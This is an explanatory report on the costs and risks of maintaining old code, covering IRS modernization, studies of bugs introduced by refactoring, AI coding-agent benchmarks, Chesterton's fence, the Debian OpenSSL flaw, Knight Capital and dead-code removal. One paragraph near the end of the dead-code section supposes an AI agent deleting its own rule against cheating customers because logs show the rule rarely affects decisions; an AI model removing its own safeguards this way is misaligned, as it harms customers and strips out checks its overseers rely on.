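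The staffing problem comes partly from the old code and partly from management. New employees increasingly do not know the old languages, and the IRS says that the employees who know them are eligible to retire. The code requires these rare skills, but managers decide whether to train people in them and whether to move the experts elsewhere. They moved experts elsewhere before the suspension that GAO reported in 2023.

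Technical difficulty probably did the most damage by prolonging the project, because the organization kept interrupting slow work. A two-year translation can be finished under one set of plans and one group of managers. The replacement that began in 2009 and was due to end in 2028 would have crossed five presidential terms, and each new administration or reorganization was another chance for someone to stop it.

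An AI agent has no close counterpart to the IRS's procurement delays and staff retirements, and if it worked much faster than the IRS, there would be less time for its plans to change halfway through. But it could well have to reproduce behaviour that its other parts rely on.

### What old systems cost

GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, published in July 2025, puts federal spending on information technology at more than $100 billion a year. About 80% of the spending agencies report goes to running and maintaining existing systems. Not all of that 80% is interest on technical debt, because new systems need maintenance too. The share spent on legacy systems is unknown because the White House budget office does not ask agencies to identify them in their spending reports.

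The IRS has the same gap in its accounts. In early 2023, GAO reported that a third of the agency's applications were legacy, some of them as much as 64 years old. Representative Gerry Connolly complained at the time that the costs of this software were still unknown, as quoted in Nextgov's *IRS not capturing the true cost of its legacy IT footprint* (2023). Without those costs, the IRS cannot do the calculation in the example above for most of its old programs.

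To find the systems most in need of replacement, GAO asked 24 agencies to name their three worst and scored the 69 they named. The top eleven were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run, though some of that spending would be necessary with any system. A figure from the Department of Education comes closer to measuring the interest on technical debt. The department's student aid office kept one old system longer than planned, at an estimated extra cost of at least $26.5 million.

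Forecasts of what a repair will save also deserve some suspicion. By December 2023, a federal modernization fund had paid for 24 projects that were expected to save about $756 million in total. GAO found that they had so far saved $14.8 million, or 2% of that amount. Many of the savings may have been due later, but an agency that approves a repair because of its expected savings should probably allow for never getting a good part of them.

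Very old systems also seem harder to finish replacing. In 2019 GAO listed ten critical systems. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing three of them, which were 14, 17 and 34 years old when listed, but none of the four that were over 40. Ten systems are too few to separate the effect of age from the effects of size and importance, and GAO had picked them because they were in trouble. Their owners, like the water company, also have no competitors, so we can learn little from these cases about how long such systems would last in a competitive market.

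Cheaper maintenance would hardly justify replacing the master file. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS spent $98 million on operating and maintaining all its tax account systems. Saving that entire sum every year forever would be worth about $980 million at a 10% discount rate, less than half of the $2 billion already spent, and about $2 billion at 5%. The comparison is rough, because the $98 million covers other programs besides the master file and leaves out the mainframes they run on. The agency describes the work as mainly a way to reduce operational risk. On that view, the $2 billion is more like an insurance premium than a loan repayment, because it protects the IRS against a tax law changing when nobody is left who can safely edit the code.

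## How often refactoring introduces bugs

The water company's decision about whether to merge its three price calculations without tests depended on a 5% chance of failure, which was only an example figure. Many programmers suspect that the real risk of refactoring is high. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey at Microsoft in which 76% of developers said that refactoring can introduce bugs and regressions. Because a survey records only developers' concerns, researchers have also searched the change histories of real programs to find out what actually goes wrong.

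### Tracing a bug to the change behind it

Programmers keep their code in a version control system, which stores every past version and records who changed which line and when. Each saved set of changes is a *commit*. Most studies of refactoring and bugs search this record with SZZ, a method named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005.

1. Find a commit that fixed a bug, usually by looking for the number of a bug report in the programmer's note.
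2. List the existing lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. For each of those lines, look up the last commit that changed it before the fix.
4. Treat those commits as the ones that introduced the bug.

The last step is an assumption, and it can be wrong even for a single line of code. Suppose the water company offers farms a lower price if they use at least 1,000 units a month.

| Year | Commit | The line afterwards |
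|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First version | `if units > 1000` |
| 2016 | Rename `units` to `usage` | `if usage > 1000` |
| 2018 | Bug fix | `if usage >= 1000` |

The bug dates from 2012, because the original line already overcharged a farm that used exactly 1,000 units. The 2016 rename changed no bills, but it was the last commit to touch the line before the fix, so SZZ wrongly identifies it as the source of the bug. Refactoring is especially prone to this error because renaming and moving code changes many lines without changing what they do.

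SZZ can also miss the change that caused a bug. If a programmer deletes the company's instruction to add 100,000, the fix is to put it back. That fix only adds lines, so SZZ has nothing to look up and misses the deletion. Kim, Cai and Kim acknowledge this limit in *An Empirical Investigation into the Role of API-Level Refactorings during Software Evolution* (2011). Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues warn in *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?* (2012) that a change which "induces" a fix in the SZZ sense need not have caused the bug. Ferreira and colleagues used an improved version of SZZ that removes 38% to 51% of the original's false positives, so about half or more remain.

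### Comparing refactored code with the rest

Bavota and colleagues studied 63 releases of three Java programs: Apache Ant, which builds programs from source code; ArgoUML, a diagram editor; and Xerces, which reads XML files. A tool compared each release with the next and found 15,008 apparent refactorings of 52 kinds. Two master's students checked them by hand and confirmed 12,922. This took about ten working days, or roughly 20 seconds per case if each student checked every one.

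Java programs consist of *classes*, which bundle data with the functions that work on it. In 15% of the refactored classes, SZZ traced a later bug to a change made between the same two releases as the refactoring. The share caused by refactoring should be lower, because a class that also received a new feature between those releases counts even if the feature caused the bug.

Bavota and colleagues concluded that refactored classes were generally no more likely than others to receive a bug-inducing change. Their own tables support a gloomier reading. Of the 59 releases in the tables, 37 had no bug-inducing changes in any class, so they could not have shown a difference. In 18 of the other 22, refactored classes had higher odds of a bug, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. (One of the 11 is doubtful, because the table gives that release of ArgoUML about 4,000 classes when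 no other release had many more than 1,600.)

Ferreira and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion from a larger sample of 27,450 refactorings in 12 open-source Java projects. They found that the odds of a bug were lower in refactored code than in code left alone. The odds ratio was 0.29 for *single* refactorings, done alone in a commit, and 0.69 for *composite* ones, in which a developer combines several on related code. They also report that about three-quarters of the buggy pieces of code had never been refactored, but this is weak evidence without knowing how much of all the code had never been refactored. If nine-tenths of it had not, bugs would be less common in unrefactored code than in refactored code.

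The study's bug data are also noisy. Only 35% of the 1,477 bug reports checked by hand described real bugs. The full data set had 6,051 reports, plus 49,250 suspected bugs that an automatic checker found in two of the projects.

The two studies may disagree because they compared refactored code with different things. Bavota and colleagues compared it with all other classes, while Ferreira and colleagues looked only at code that already showed signs of poor design, such as overlong functions. The comparison matters because developers tend to refactor code that is already giving them trouble.

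In a hypothetical program with 1,000 classes, 100 are troublesome and each has a 20% chance of a bug in the coming year, while the other 900 each have a 2% chance. The developers refactor 50 of the troublesome classes and halve their risk to 10%. Those 50 should then produce 5 bugs, and the other 950 should produce 28, a rate of about 3%. The refactored code looks more than three times as bug-prone as the rest, even though refactoring made it safer. Comparing it only with the 50 troublesome classes that nobody refactored, which still have a 20% risk, correctly shows that refactoring halved the risk.

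Even that comparison is imperfect, because developers may choose which troublesome classes to refactor by how easy they are to repair. Assigning refactorings at random would avoid this problem, but none of these studies did that.

### Which refactorings are risky

Bavota and colleagues identified changes to class hierarchies as the riskiest kind of refactoring. In a Java class hierarchy, a *subclass* inherits functions from a more general class above it.

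| Refactoring | Classes refactored | Share with a later bug |
|---|---|---|
| Move a function from subclasses to the class above | 15 | 40% |
| Split off part of a class as a new subclass | 10 | 40% |
| Replace a temporary variable with the expression it stood for | 239 | 26% |
| Turn part of a long function into a new function | 374 | 21% |
| Rename a function | 1,158 | 15% |
| Move a function from a class down to its subclasses | 45 | 0% |

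The finding is based on the top two rows, which together cover 25 classes. Nine kinds of refactoring in the full table move code up or down a hierarchy, or add or remove a level. Of the 169 classes they affected, 17 (10%) later had a bug, compared with 15% of refactored classes in general.

Ferreira and colleagues found no bugs after refactorings that moved functions up or down a class hierarchy. Of the bugs that followed single refactorings, 54% came after a developer had turned part of a function into a new function. That figure doesn't measure how often extracting a function leads to a bug. Extraction is very common, and if developers do it much more often than any other refactoring, most bugs will follow it even if each extraction is quite safe.

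They also advise developers to combine refactorings where possible, because bugs later appeared in the code affected by 5.8% of single refactorings but only 1.8% of composite ones. The gap depends heavily on one project, the database Derby, which accounted for more than half of the composite refactorings and had almost no bugs after them. Without Derby, the figures are 6.7% and 3.9%, and in five of the 12 projects, composite refactorings were more likely than single ones to be followed by bugs.

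Individual cases show more clearly how ordinary mistakes during refactoring introduce bugs. ArgoUML's developers moved the settings for shadows into a new subclass, because only some figures can have shadows. Afterwards the shadows looked right while a user was drawing a diagram, but disappeared after the user saved, closed and reopened it. In another case, a developer moved some lines into a new function and accidentally swapped two instructions. The program still added each new diagram to its list but no longer selected it.

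### Refactoring mixed with other work

Developers often refactor while adding a feature or fixing a bug, a habit known as *floss refactoring*. Kim and colleagues studied its effects in 26,523 revisions of the text editor jEdit, the email program Columba and part of the Eclipse programming environment. They looked only at refactorings visible from outside a function, such as renaming it, moving it or changing its inputs.

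Bug fixes became more frequent after refactoring. In Eclipse, an average of 26.1% of the five revisions before a refactoring contained a bug fix, compared with 30.3% of the five after it. Of the revisions that included a refactoring, 32% were followed by a bug fix in the same function within 20 revisions, compared with 14% of other revisions.

To find out why, Kim and colleagues read through 50 cases from Eclipse in which a fix followed a refactoring.

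| What had happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| A bug fix mixed with refactoring was incomplete and needed another fix | 25 |
| The later fix had nothing to do with the refactoring | 18 |
| The developer had refactored to make a planned fix easier | 3 |
| The refactoring itself was wrong | 3 |
| The developer discovered a new problem after refactoring | 1 |

One of the three faulty refactorings was a rename. The developer corrected a function's name but forgot a matching label in an XML file, and fixed the mistake ten revisions later.

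Kim and colleagues attribute the 25 cases in the top row to mistakes in floss refactoring, but some may have been ordinary mistakes in fixing the bug. In their example, a developer fixed the same bug twice because the first fix was incorrect, and the refactoring in the same revision may have been harmless. If the sample is typical, faulty refactoring on its own explains 6% of the later fixes and affects about 2% of all revisions with a refactoring. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the true figure is probably well below 32%.

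Ferreira and colleagues reach conflicting conclusions about floss refactoring. In their summary, they write that code affected by it is often bug-prone, but in their results section they write that such code is less bug-prone than code affected by pure refactoring. They judged this by how many further changes a piece of code went through before someone reported a bug in it. The median was 19 for both kinds of refactoring. Any of those later changes could have introduced the bug, so it is hard to attribute it to the refactoring.

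One documented case clearly links refactoring to a bug. In October 2015, a developer working on a new feature for Spring Boot, a toolkit for building Java applications, moved nine lines of a long function into a new one. The new function did not receive the options users type when starting a program. Four months later, someone upgraded to the new version and reported that it no longer loaded a configuration file.

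### What the estimates mean for a single decision

The water company's merger would take 40 days and save 100, but a failure would lose 2,000 days, so the merger is worth doing only if the chance of failure is below 3%. Some published figures are below 3% and others are above it.

| Figure used as the chance of failure | Value | Expected cost in days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite refactorings in code that became buggy (Ferreira and colleagues) | 1.8% | 75 | Go ahead |
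| Revisions with a faulty refactoring (estimated from Kim and colleagues) | 2% | 80 | Go ahead |
| Single refactorings in code that became buggy (Ferreira and colleagues) | 5.8% | 155 | Leave it |
| Refactored classes with a later bug (Bavota and colleagues) | 15% | 340 | Leave it |

Some of the spread comes from counting different things, since one revision can contain several refactorings and one class can go through many revisions. Testing probably matters too. Good tests catch many mistakes before a change is committed, so those mistakes never appear in the project's history as bugs, while a project with weak tests may release them to users. In Ferreira and colleagues' data, bug rates ranged from under 1% of single refactorings in Ant to about 15% in Spring Boot, though differences in how projects record bugs could also explain this.

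The table also counts every bug as a disaster, though few are. In 31 of the 32 Eclipse cases where the later fix was related to the refactoring, the same developer made both changes, often within ten revisions. If a typical failure takes up 50 days instead of 2,000, even a 15% chance of one adds an average of only 7.5 days to the merger. Fear of regressions is therefore a good reason to leave code alone when a mistake would be very expensive or hard to notice, as in the tax authority's master file, but a weaker reason to neglect ordinary code.

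Developers in Kim and colleagues' study refactored 39.1% more often in the 30 revisions before a major release than in the 30 after it, which suggests they didn't see refactoring as especially dangerous. Perhaps they did so because it helped with fixes that had to be in the release. Bugs introduced and fixed close to a refactoring tended to take less time to fix after it, though small repairs to the refactoring itself may explain part of that. The share of files with newly introduced bugs stayed about the same.

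### AI agents in repeated maintenance

Researchers can give many AI agents the same program, ask for the same changes and run the same tests after each change, which they can't do when studying records of past human work.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks, built from 68 open-source Python projects. The agents start with an old version of a project and try to make it pass the tests for a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another edits the code to meet them. They repeat this for at most 20 rounds.

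Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression at some point along the way. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, avoided regressions in more than half. These figures sound worse than the risk of a single edit, because the risk builds up over many rounds. With a 6.7% chance of a regression in each of 20 rounds, an agent would get through a quarter of its tasks cleanly. With a 3.4% chance, it would get through half. (The calculation assumes that every task lasts 20 rounds and that the rounds are independent. Stronger models finished sooner, so their risk per round may have been higher than this suggests.)

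The agents were also forbidden to run any tests, which is an unusual restriction. A separate system ran the tests between rounds. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents make mistakes before their work is checked. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often human programmers would break something under the same rule.

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote programs from descriptions and then extended their own code as new requirements arrived. The benchmark covered 36 programs and 196 steps in total, and the agents never saw the tests. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps, or 28.1% when tests carried over from earlier steps were left out. The difference between the two figures includes regressions but also old mistakes that the agent never fixed, so it overstates how often new work broke something.

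The structure of the code usually got worse as well. Orlanski and colleagues define *erosion* as the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' programs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written projects, and the agents' average level was twice as high. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the same central function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 in eight steps. Lehman described the same habit of putting new capability on top of an old structure, though in his examples it took years.

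It is less clear that erosion did any harm. It had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next step, and only a weak one with how much that step cost. The program's length predicted cost better. Eight steps may be too few for bad structure to cause trouble. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step as in the human projects, but a step in their benchmark adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change only a few lines.

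Telling the agents to avoid common bad habits made their code cleaner from the start, but in most cases the code still got worse with each step. The instructions did not make the programs more correct. With them, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. An agent told to write tidy code may put effort into tidiness that it could have put into correctness.

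Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness when they measured maintainability. On the tasks they solved, the models changed fewer lines than the human developers had, but all 20 generally scored worse on a standard maintainability index. Newer models from the same company always did better overall, so later models would probably improve on these results.

According to *TDAD* (2026), a paper on reducing regressions, the widely used SWE-bench benchmark tests whether a coding agent has broken existing behaviour, but its leaderboard leaves out those results. The paper also cites a study of 33,000 changes that agents proposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. Regressions and failed automatic checks were among the most common reasons projects rejected the changes.

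### Twice the output, the same revert rate

AI tools seem to have a much better record at one medium-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. Output was close to that goal ten months later, when the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

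The rates of reverts (rollbacks of a single change) and of fixes made after a change had gone in both stayed flat over the period. The benchmarks and the company measured different things, which may explain much of the contrast. A benchmark counts any test that stops passing, even for one round. The company counted a mistake only if it passed the checks and someone later noticed it and thought it worth undoing or repairing.

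Even when the failure rate stays flat, the number of failures grows with the number of changes. If 2% of changes need reverting, a team that makes 100 changes a month has two reverts, and a team that makes 200 has four. A company that doubles its output must either make each change safer or accept twice as many failures.

The figures may also miss some bugs. The study ended in the month when output approached its target, and the Spring Boot bug took four months to surface. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled, automated reviews had come to cover more changes than human ones, and people increasingly approved changes without comment, so some mistakes could stay hidden for longer. He and colleagues also caution that the company was unusually well suited to AI tools, and that its developers chose when to start using them.

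The company's core program dates from 2012. When He and colleagues compared repositories created before and after 2022, they found that the extra output came mostly from the newer ones, with barely any gain in the legacy ones. Developers may have moved most new work into new repositories. But if the old code itself held them back, the time it takes to write a change was probably not the main obstacle there, and speeding up that work would do little to get old code rewritten.

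## Code nobody understands, removed or left in place

Part of the difficulty with old code is finding out what it is for. A programmer who doesn't know has to choose between deleting something that may be needed and keeping something that may be useless or even dangerous. The developers of Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, deleted such code, and Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, kept it, with bad results in both cases.

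### Chesterton's fence

The best-known argument for caution comes from *The Thing*, a 1929 book of essays by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. He imagines a reformer who sees no use in a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer replies that he may be allowed to destroy it, but only once he can explain what it is for. Chesterton reasons that somebody built the fence expecting it to do some good, and a person who doesn't know what that good was cannot judge whether it was worth having.

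This is a rule about evidence. Failing to see a use for something is evidence that it has none only if you would probably have seen the use had there been one. Suppose that 30% of the odd-looking instructions in the water company's program still do something necessary. An experienced programmer misses the purpose of such an instruction one time in ten, and a newcomer misses it eight times in ten. If m is the chance of missing it, then after a programmer has looked and found no purpose, the chance that the instruction is still needed is

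0.3 × m / (0.3 × m + 0.7).

This is about 4% for the experienced programmer and about 26% for the newcomer, so the newcomer has learned very little from failing to see a purpose.

Chesterton does not claim that the fence should stay, that its builder was wise or that the builder's reason still holds. He also does not say how much work it takes to find the reason, or what to do if the builder is dead and left no record. His assumption that somebody had a reason is weaker for code than for fences. A programmer who needs three lines may copy twenty from another program, leaving seventeen that have no purpose.

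### Debian's missing randomness

Debian's volunteers package other people's programs, including OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. In April 2006, a user named Richard Kettlewell filed the Debian bug report *valgrind-clean the RNG*. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) explains that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had warned that OpenSSL's random number generator was reading memory before anything had stored a value there. In most programs that is a mistake because the contents are unpredictable, but this does no harm in a random number generator.

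The same instruction appeared at two places in the file, lines 247 and 467:

`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

The same statement appeared twice in OpenSSL's random number generator, each time mixing the contents of a piece of memory into the generator's internal state. At line 467 the memory held leftover data that the generator didn't need, but at line 247 it held the random data that programs had collected for the generator to use. A comment reproduced at Financial Cryptography (2008), a blog, points out that Kettlewell had asked only about line 467. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package for Debian, removed line 247 as well, and without it the function for adding randomness did nothing.

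Roeckx had first asked the OpenSSL developers on their mailing list, where he quoted both lines and wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). According to Andres P (2010), writing on a mailing list for another version of Linux, the OpenSSL developer Ulf Möller replied that he favoured the change if it stopped Valgrind's warnings. ASK, who later reprinted Roeckx's message on a cryptography mailing list, guessed that nobody at OpenSSL had checked which code Roeckx meant.

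Chesterton's test requires whoever wants to remove the fence to be able to explain its use, and permission from somebody else is not enough. Roeckx did stop and ask, as people often take Chesterton to advise, but he could not explain line 247, and Möller's reported answer did not explain it either.

A switch around line 467 left the line out when a programmer was testing with Purify, a tool similar to Valgrind. Line 247 had no such switch, which suggests that the programmers who wrote the code thought only line 467 was dispensable. But their comment beside line 467 read "purify complains", which records the symptom but not the reason. Young (2008), in *The perils of security tools*, wrote that the code came from his own earlier library and that he was partly at fault for not explaining why the warning was irrelevant.

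After the change, only one varying value still went into the seed, the starting point from which the generator computes its output (Schneier on Security, *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux*, 2008). That value was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program, and Linux normally had fewer than 33,000 of them. Debian's program for making SSH keys, which people use to log in to distant computers, could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size (Russ Cox, *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, 2008). An attacker could compute them all in advance and, at ten login attempts a second, try every one in 55 minutes.

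Ordinary tests would have had little chance of catching this, because each weak key worked and looked random on its own. The fault showed only when many keys were compared. Even a thousand keys made in a row on one machine could all have been different, because Linux assigns process IDs in sequence. Comparing keys from different machines would have revealed the fault sooner. If their process IDs were spread evenly, about 213 keys would have given a 50% chance of including a duplicate.

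The error lasted about 20 months. Debian closed the bug report in May 2006, but Cox dates the damage to September 2006. Debian's security advisory, which Mondoo reproduces, also dates the weak keys from a later version of the package. Luciano Bello found the flaw, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. Correcting the package could not repair existing keys, so the advisory told users to create new ones. Computers that had never run Debian were also at risk if somebody had copied a weak key onto them.

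### Knight Capital's retired code

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after a server ran a function that the company had retired nine years earlier. The account below follows the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

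Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones to send to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have sent orders indefinitely if anyone had run it.

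In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Within about 45 minutes, that server had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

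That morning, before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working. Those servers still had Power Peg too, and orders were still arriving with the flag set for its new purpose. Without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers as well, which made the losses worse.

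Keeping Power Peg in 2003 took no work, and for nine years it did no obvious harm. It might have stayed idle longer if Knight had chosen a new flag. The retired function made one missed server very expensive, but the SEC put most of the blame on missing controls, including a second check on the installation and a limit that would have stopped the trading automatically. Knight paid $12 million in the settlement, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first case under the rule requiring such controls.

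Code that nobody runs can break without anyone noticing, because programmers keep changing the code around it. Uber's *Introducing Piranha*, about a tool for removing code behind outdated flags, warns that a fault in the system managing the flags could switch such code back on. Dead code also makes programs harder to understand, according to earlier research described in *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023). The same research found that it made programs harder to maintain for developers unfamiliar with them, as maintainers of legacy code usually are.

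The rule for a single change therefore needs another term. If q is the probability that leaving a part in place causes a failure and K is the cost of that failure, the change is worth making when

S + q × K > W + p × L.

Say the water company's program still contains a routine for a drought surcharge that the company dropped years ago. Deleting it would take 2 days and save 5 days of reading and testing. There is a 1% chance that something still needs the routine, in which case the company would lose 500 days by deleting it, or 5 on average. Deletion would therefore take an average of 7 days to save 5, so the company leaves the routine alone. But if there is also a 0.5% chance that someone will switch the surcharge on by accident and lose the company 2,000 days, deletion saves another 10 days on average. The total saving is then 15 days, and the company should delete the routine.

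### Hyrum's law

Even a programmer who understands every line of a program may not know what other people use it for. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that if a system has enough users, each behaviour they can observe will have somebody relying on it, whatever the system's makers promised. *Hyrum's Law* (2022), a blog post, takes an example from the book *Software Engineering at Google*. If a program stores items in a form that guarantees no particular order, but they come out in the same order every time, users may start to depend on that order.

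The chance that somebody relies on an accidental behaviour rises quickly with the number of users. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance of relying on it, independently of the others. With 100 users, there is a 90% chance that nobody relies on it. With 1,000 users that falls to 37%, and with 10,000 to about 1 in 22,000. Taken literally, the law overstates this risk for small programs, which have plenty of quirks that nobody has noticed.

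A water company's billing program might produce bills in order of account number only because it reads the customer file in that order. The firm that posts the bills has set its machine to start a new sack whenever the account numbers reach the next postal district. A programmer could study the code for a month without learning this, because the postal firm appears nowhere in it. If she made the program faster by processing customers in a different order, the bills would still be correct, but thousands would go into the wrong sacks.

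Chesterton's question about a fence was why someone had built it. For code, the answer is not enough, because it does not show what depends on the code now, and a part that has lost its first purpose may have acquired another. This is why the US tax authority, when translating its master file, also had to test the systems that used the output.

### Deleting code that nobody uses

Google and Meta delete a great deal of code based on evidence that nobody uses it now, without first asking why anyone wrote it.

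Google uses a system called Sensenmann to find unused code, as Norman (2023) describes on the company's testing blog. Google's build system records which libraries go into each program, so Sensenmann can find libraries that no program includes. To find unused programs, it checks logs, since every internal program writes an entry when it runs. If a program has not run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it, along with any libraries that nothing else needs. It ignores test runs because Google's automatic tests would otherwise make every tested library look useful forever.

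Engineers review the proposed deletions and can exempt code, for instance if it runs where Google cannot collect logs. By 2023 Sensenmann was submitting more than 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. Norman cites an estimate that it had paid for itself tens of times over in saved maintenance, but he does not say how often deletions were mistaken.

SCARF, Meta's system for removing dead code, combines a map of which pieces of code refer to which others with records of actual use. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) explains that the map alone can make unused code look necessary. For example, a website may have a table linking each web address to the code that handles it, so all of that code appears to be needed. If the logs show that nobody requests one of the addresses, SCARF can remove its entry and the code behind it. SCARF also searches for plain-text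 mentions of a piece of code's name, because some languages let a program call code by giving its name as text.

In five years, SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines through over 370,000 change requests, or about 270 lines per request. The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), a conference paper, gives 104 million lines for the last year. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the deletions happened in that year. Meta acknowledges that wrong deletions sometimes reach its live systems, but like Google, it publishes no count of them.

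According to Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023), SCARF does not automatically delete anything that shows any sign of use, though an engineer can overrule this, for instance if an unwanted service still gets one request a day. Stored data has a further safeguard because deleting it is harder to undo. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes a trial period in which SCARF blocks all access to the data before deleting it, so any program that still needs the data fails while the data still exists.

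Logs must run long enough to catch rare uses. Suppose the water company still has 1,000 five-dial meters, and each counts about 80 units a month. Together they pass zero about ten times a year. If a programmer spends one month logging the instruction that adds 100,000, there is a 45% chance that the log stays empty and the instruction looks dead. After a full year, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000. Code needed once in twenty years, such as a procedure for a major flood, could easily look dead even after a year of logging.

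In logs of this kind, Debian's line 247 would have appeared live, because it ran whenever a program added randomness, and Power Peg would have appeared idle for years before 2012. But such logs cannot identify code that runs and achieves nothing, such as the water company's second sort of its customer list. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026) examines machine-learned proposals for deleting this kind of redundant code. On a set of difficult programming tasks, 61 of the 89 accepted deletions from the best ranking based on conventional analysis were unused imports, which are references to libraries that the code never calls. The learned proposals extended to expressions and conditions that no analysis could prove unnecessary, so they could be accepted only by running the shortened code and checking the results. Debian's change might well have passed such a check, since the keys still worked.

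Removing unused code is still a small part of maintenance, even at Meta. In *Code Improvement Practices at Meta*, Mockus, Rigby and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and tags of the company's code changes for words that suggest cleaning up. Such words appeared in 14.2% of changes, but the word "dead" appeared in only 0.5%. Meta also advises its teams to spend 20% to 30% of their engineering effort on improving code and tools. These competitive companies, with their skilled engineers, evidently think removing code that never runs is worthwhile. Large systems may therefore keep less unused code than the older examples suggest, at least where the owner is big enough to automate its removal.

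### When to wait and when to investigate

The odd instruction that the newcomer at the water company found has a 26% chance of being necessary. Deleting it would save 10 days of work, but if it is needed, deleting it would add 400. Deletion would therefore add an average of 104 days to save 10, so she should leave it. If she could find out for certain what it does, she would have a 74% chance of learning that it is useless and saving the 10 days, which is an average saving of 7.4 days. If finding out would take a month, she has good reason to leave the instruction alone without understanding it.

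The answer changes if the company has to rewrite the surrounding code anyway, perhaps because it is buying new meters. If the instruction is necessary, a rewrite by people who do not understand it might have a 50% chance of breaking it. The average loss is then 0.26 × 0.5 × 400, or 52 days. Investigating first would prevent that loss too, which raises the value of the investigation to about 59 days. Knight was in a similar position when it moved the counter in 2005 and when it reused the flag in 2012. Both times it was changing something Power Peg depended on, so leaving Power Peg unexamined was no longer the cautious choice.

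Waiting makes more sense if the company learns something in the meantime from a log or a trial removal. Otherwise the question usually gets harder, because the people who could have answered it retire. But a trial removal only helps if a failure would be visible and possible to undo. The Debian error met neither condition, since programs kept running and the weak keys remained weak after the repair. When a part protects against a silent failure, someone has to understand it before removing it, however long that takes.

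An AI agent cleaning up its own program might find logs very easy to keep, but they could mislead it about its values. A rule against cheating customers might change the agent's behaviour only when cheating would be profitable and nobody would notice. If such cases are rare, the rule could go years without affecting a decision. An agent that deleted whatever had made no recent difference would then delete the rule, even if keeping it did not make the agent less competitive.

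## Why software runs slower than it could

Google and Meta delete code that never runs, but code that runs every day and gives the right answers can also be wasteful, sometimes enormously. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) made one small calculation run about 60,000 times faster.

### From seven hours to half a second

The calculation multiplies two matrices, each a grid of numbers with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. Four lines of Python, a popular language that is easy to write, complete it in about seven hours. *How to restart Moore's law programmatically. Acceleration of software thousands of times* reproduces the running times of this version and six faster ones.

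| Version | Running time in seconds | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 |
| C, using all 18 cores | 69.8 | 7.8 |
| The same, working in blocks | 3.80 | 18.4 |
| The same, with several numbers per instruction | 1.10 | 3.5 |
| The same, with instructions chosen for the processor | 0.41 | 2.7 |

Mytton, in *Paper notes*, gives the total speed-up as 62,806 times. Even the last version reaches only about 40% of the processor's theoretical maximum.

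Leiserson (2018) explains in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture on a similar example, that Python is slow because another program, the interpreter, reads each statement and works out what to do every time the statement runs. The innermost statement in the lecture's example runs 69 billion times. A compiler translates a C program into the machine's own instructions once, in advance. Java mixes the two methods.

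Working in blocks helps because a processor keeps recently used numbers in a small, fast memory called the cache, and takes much longer to fetch anything else. Computing one row of the result, which contains 4,096 numbers, takes about 16.8 million memory reads and writes. Computing a block of 64 rows by 64 columns, which also contains 4,096 numbers, takes only about 528,000, because the program uses each fetched number many times.

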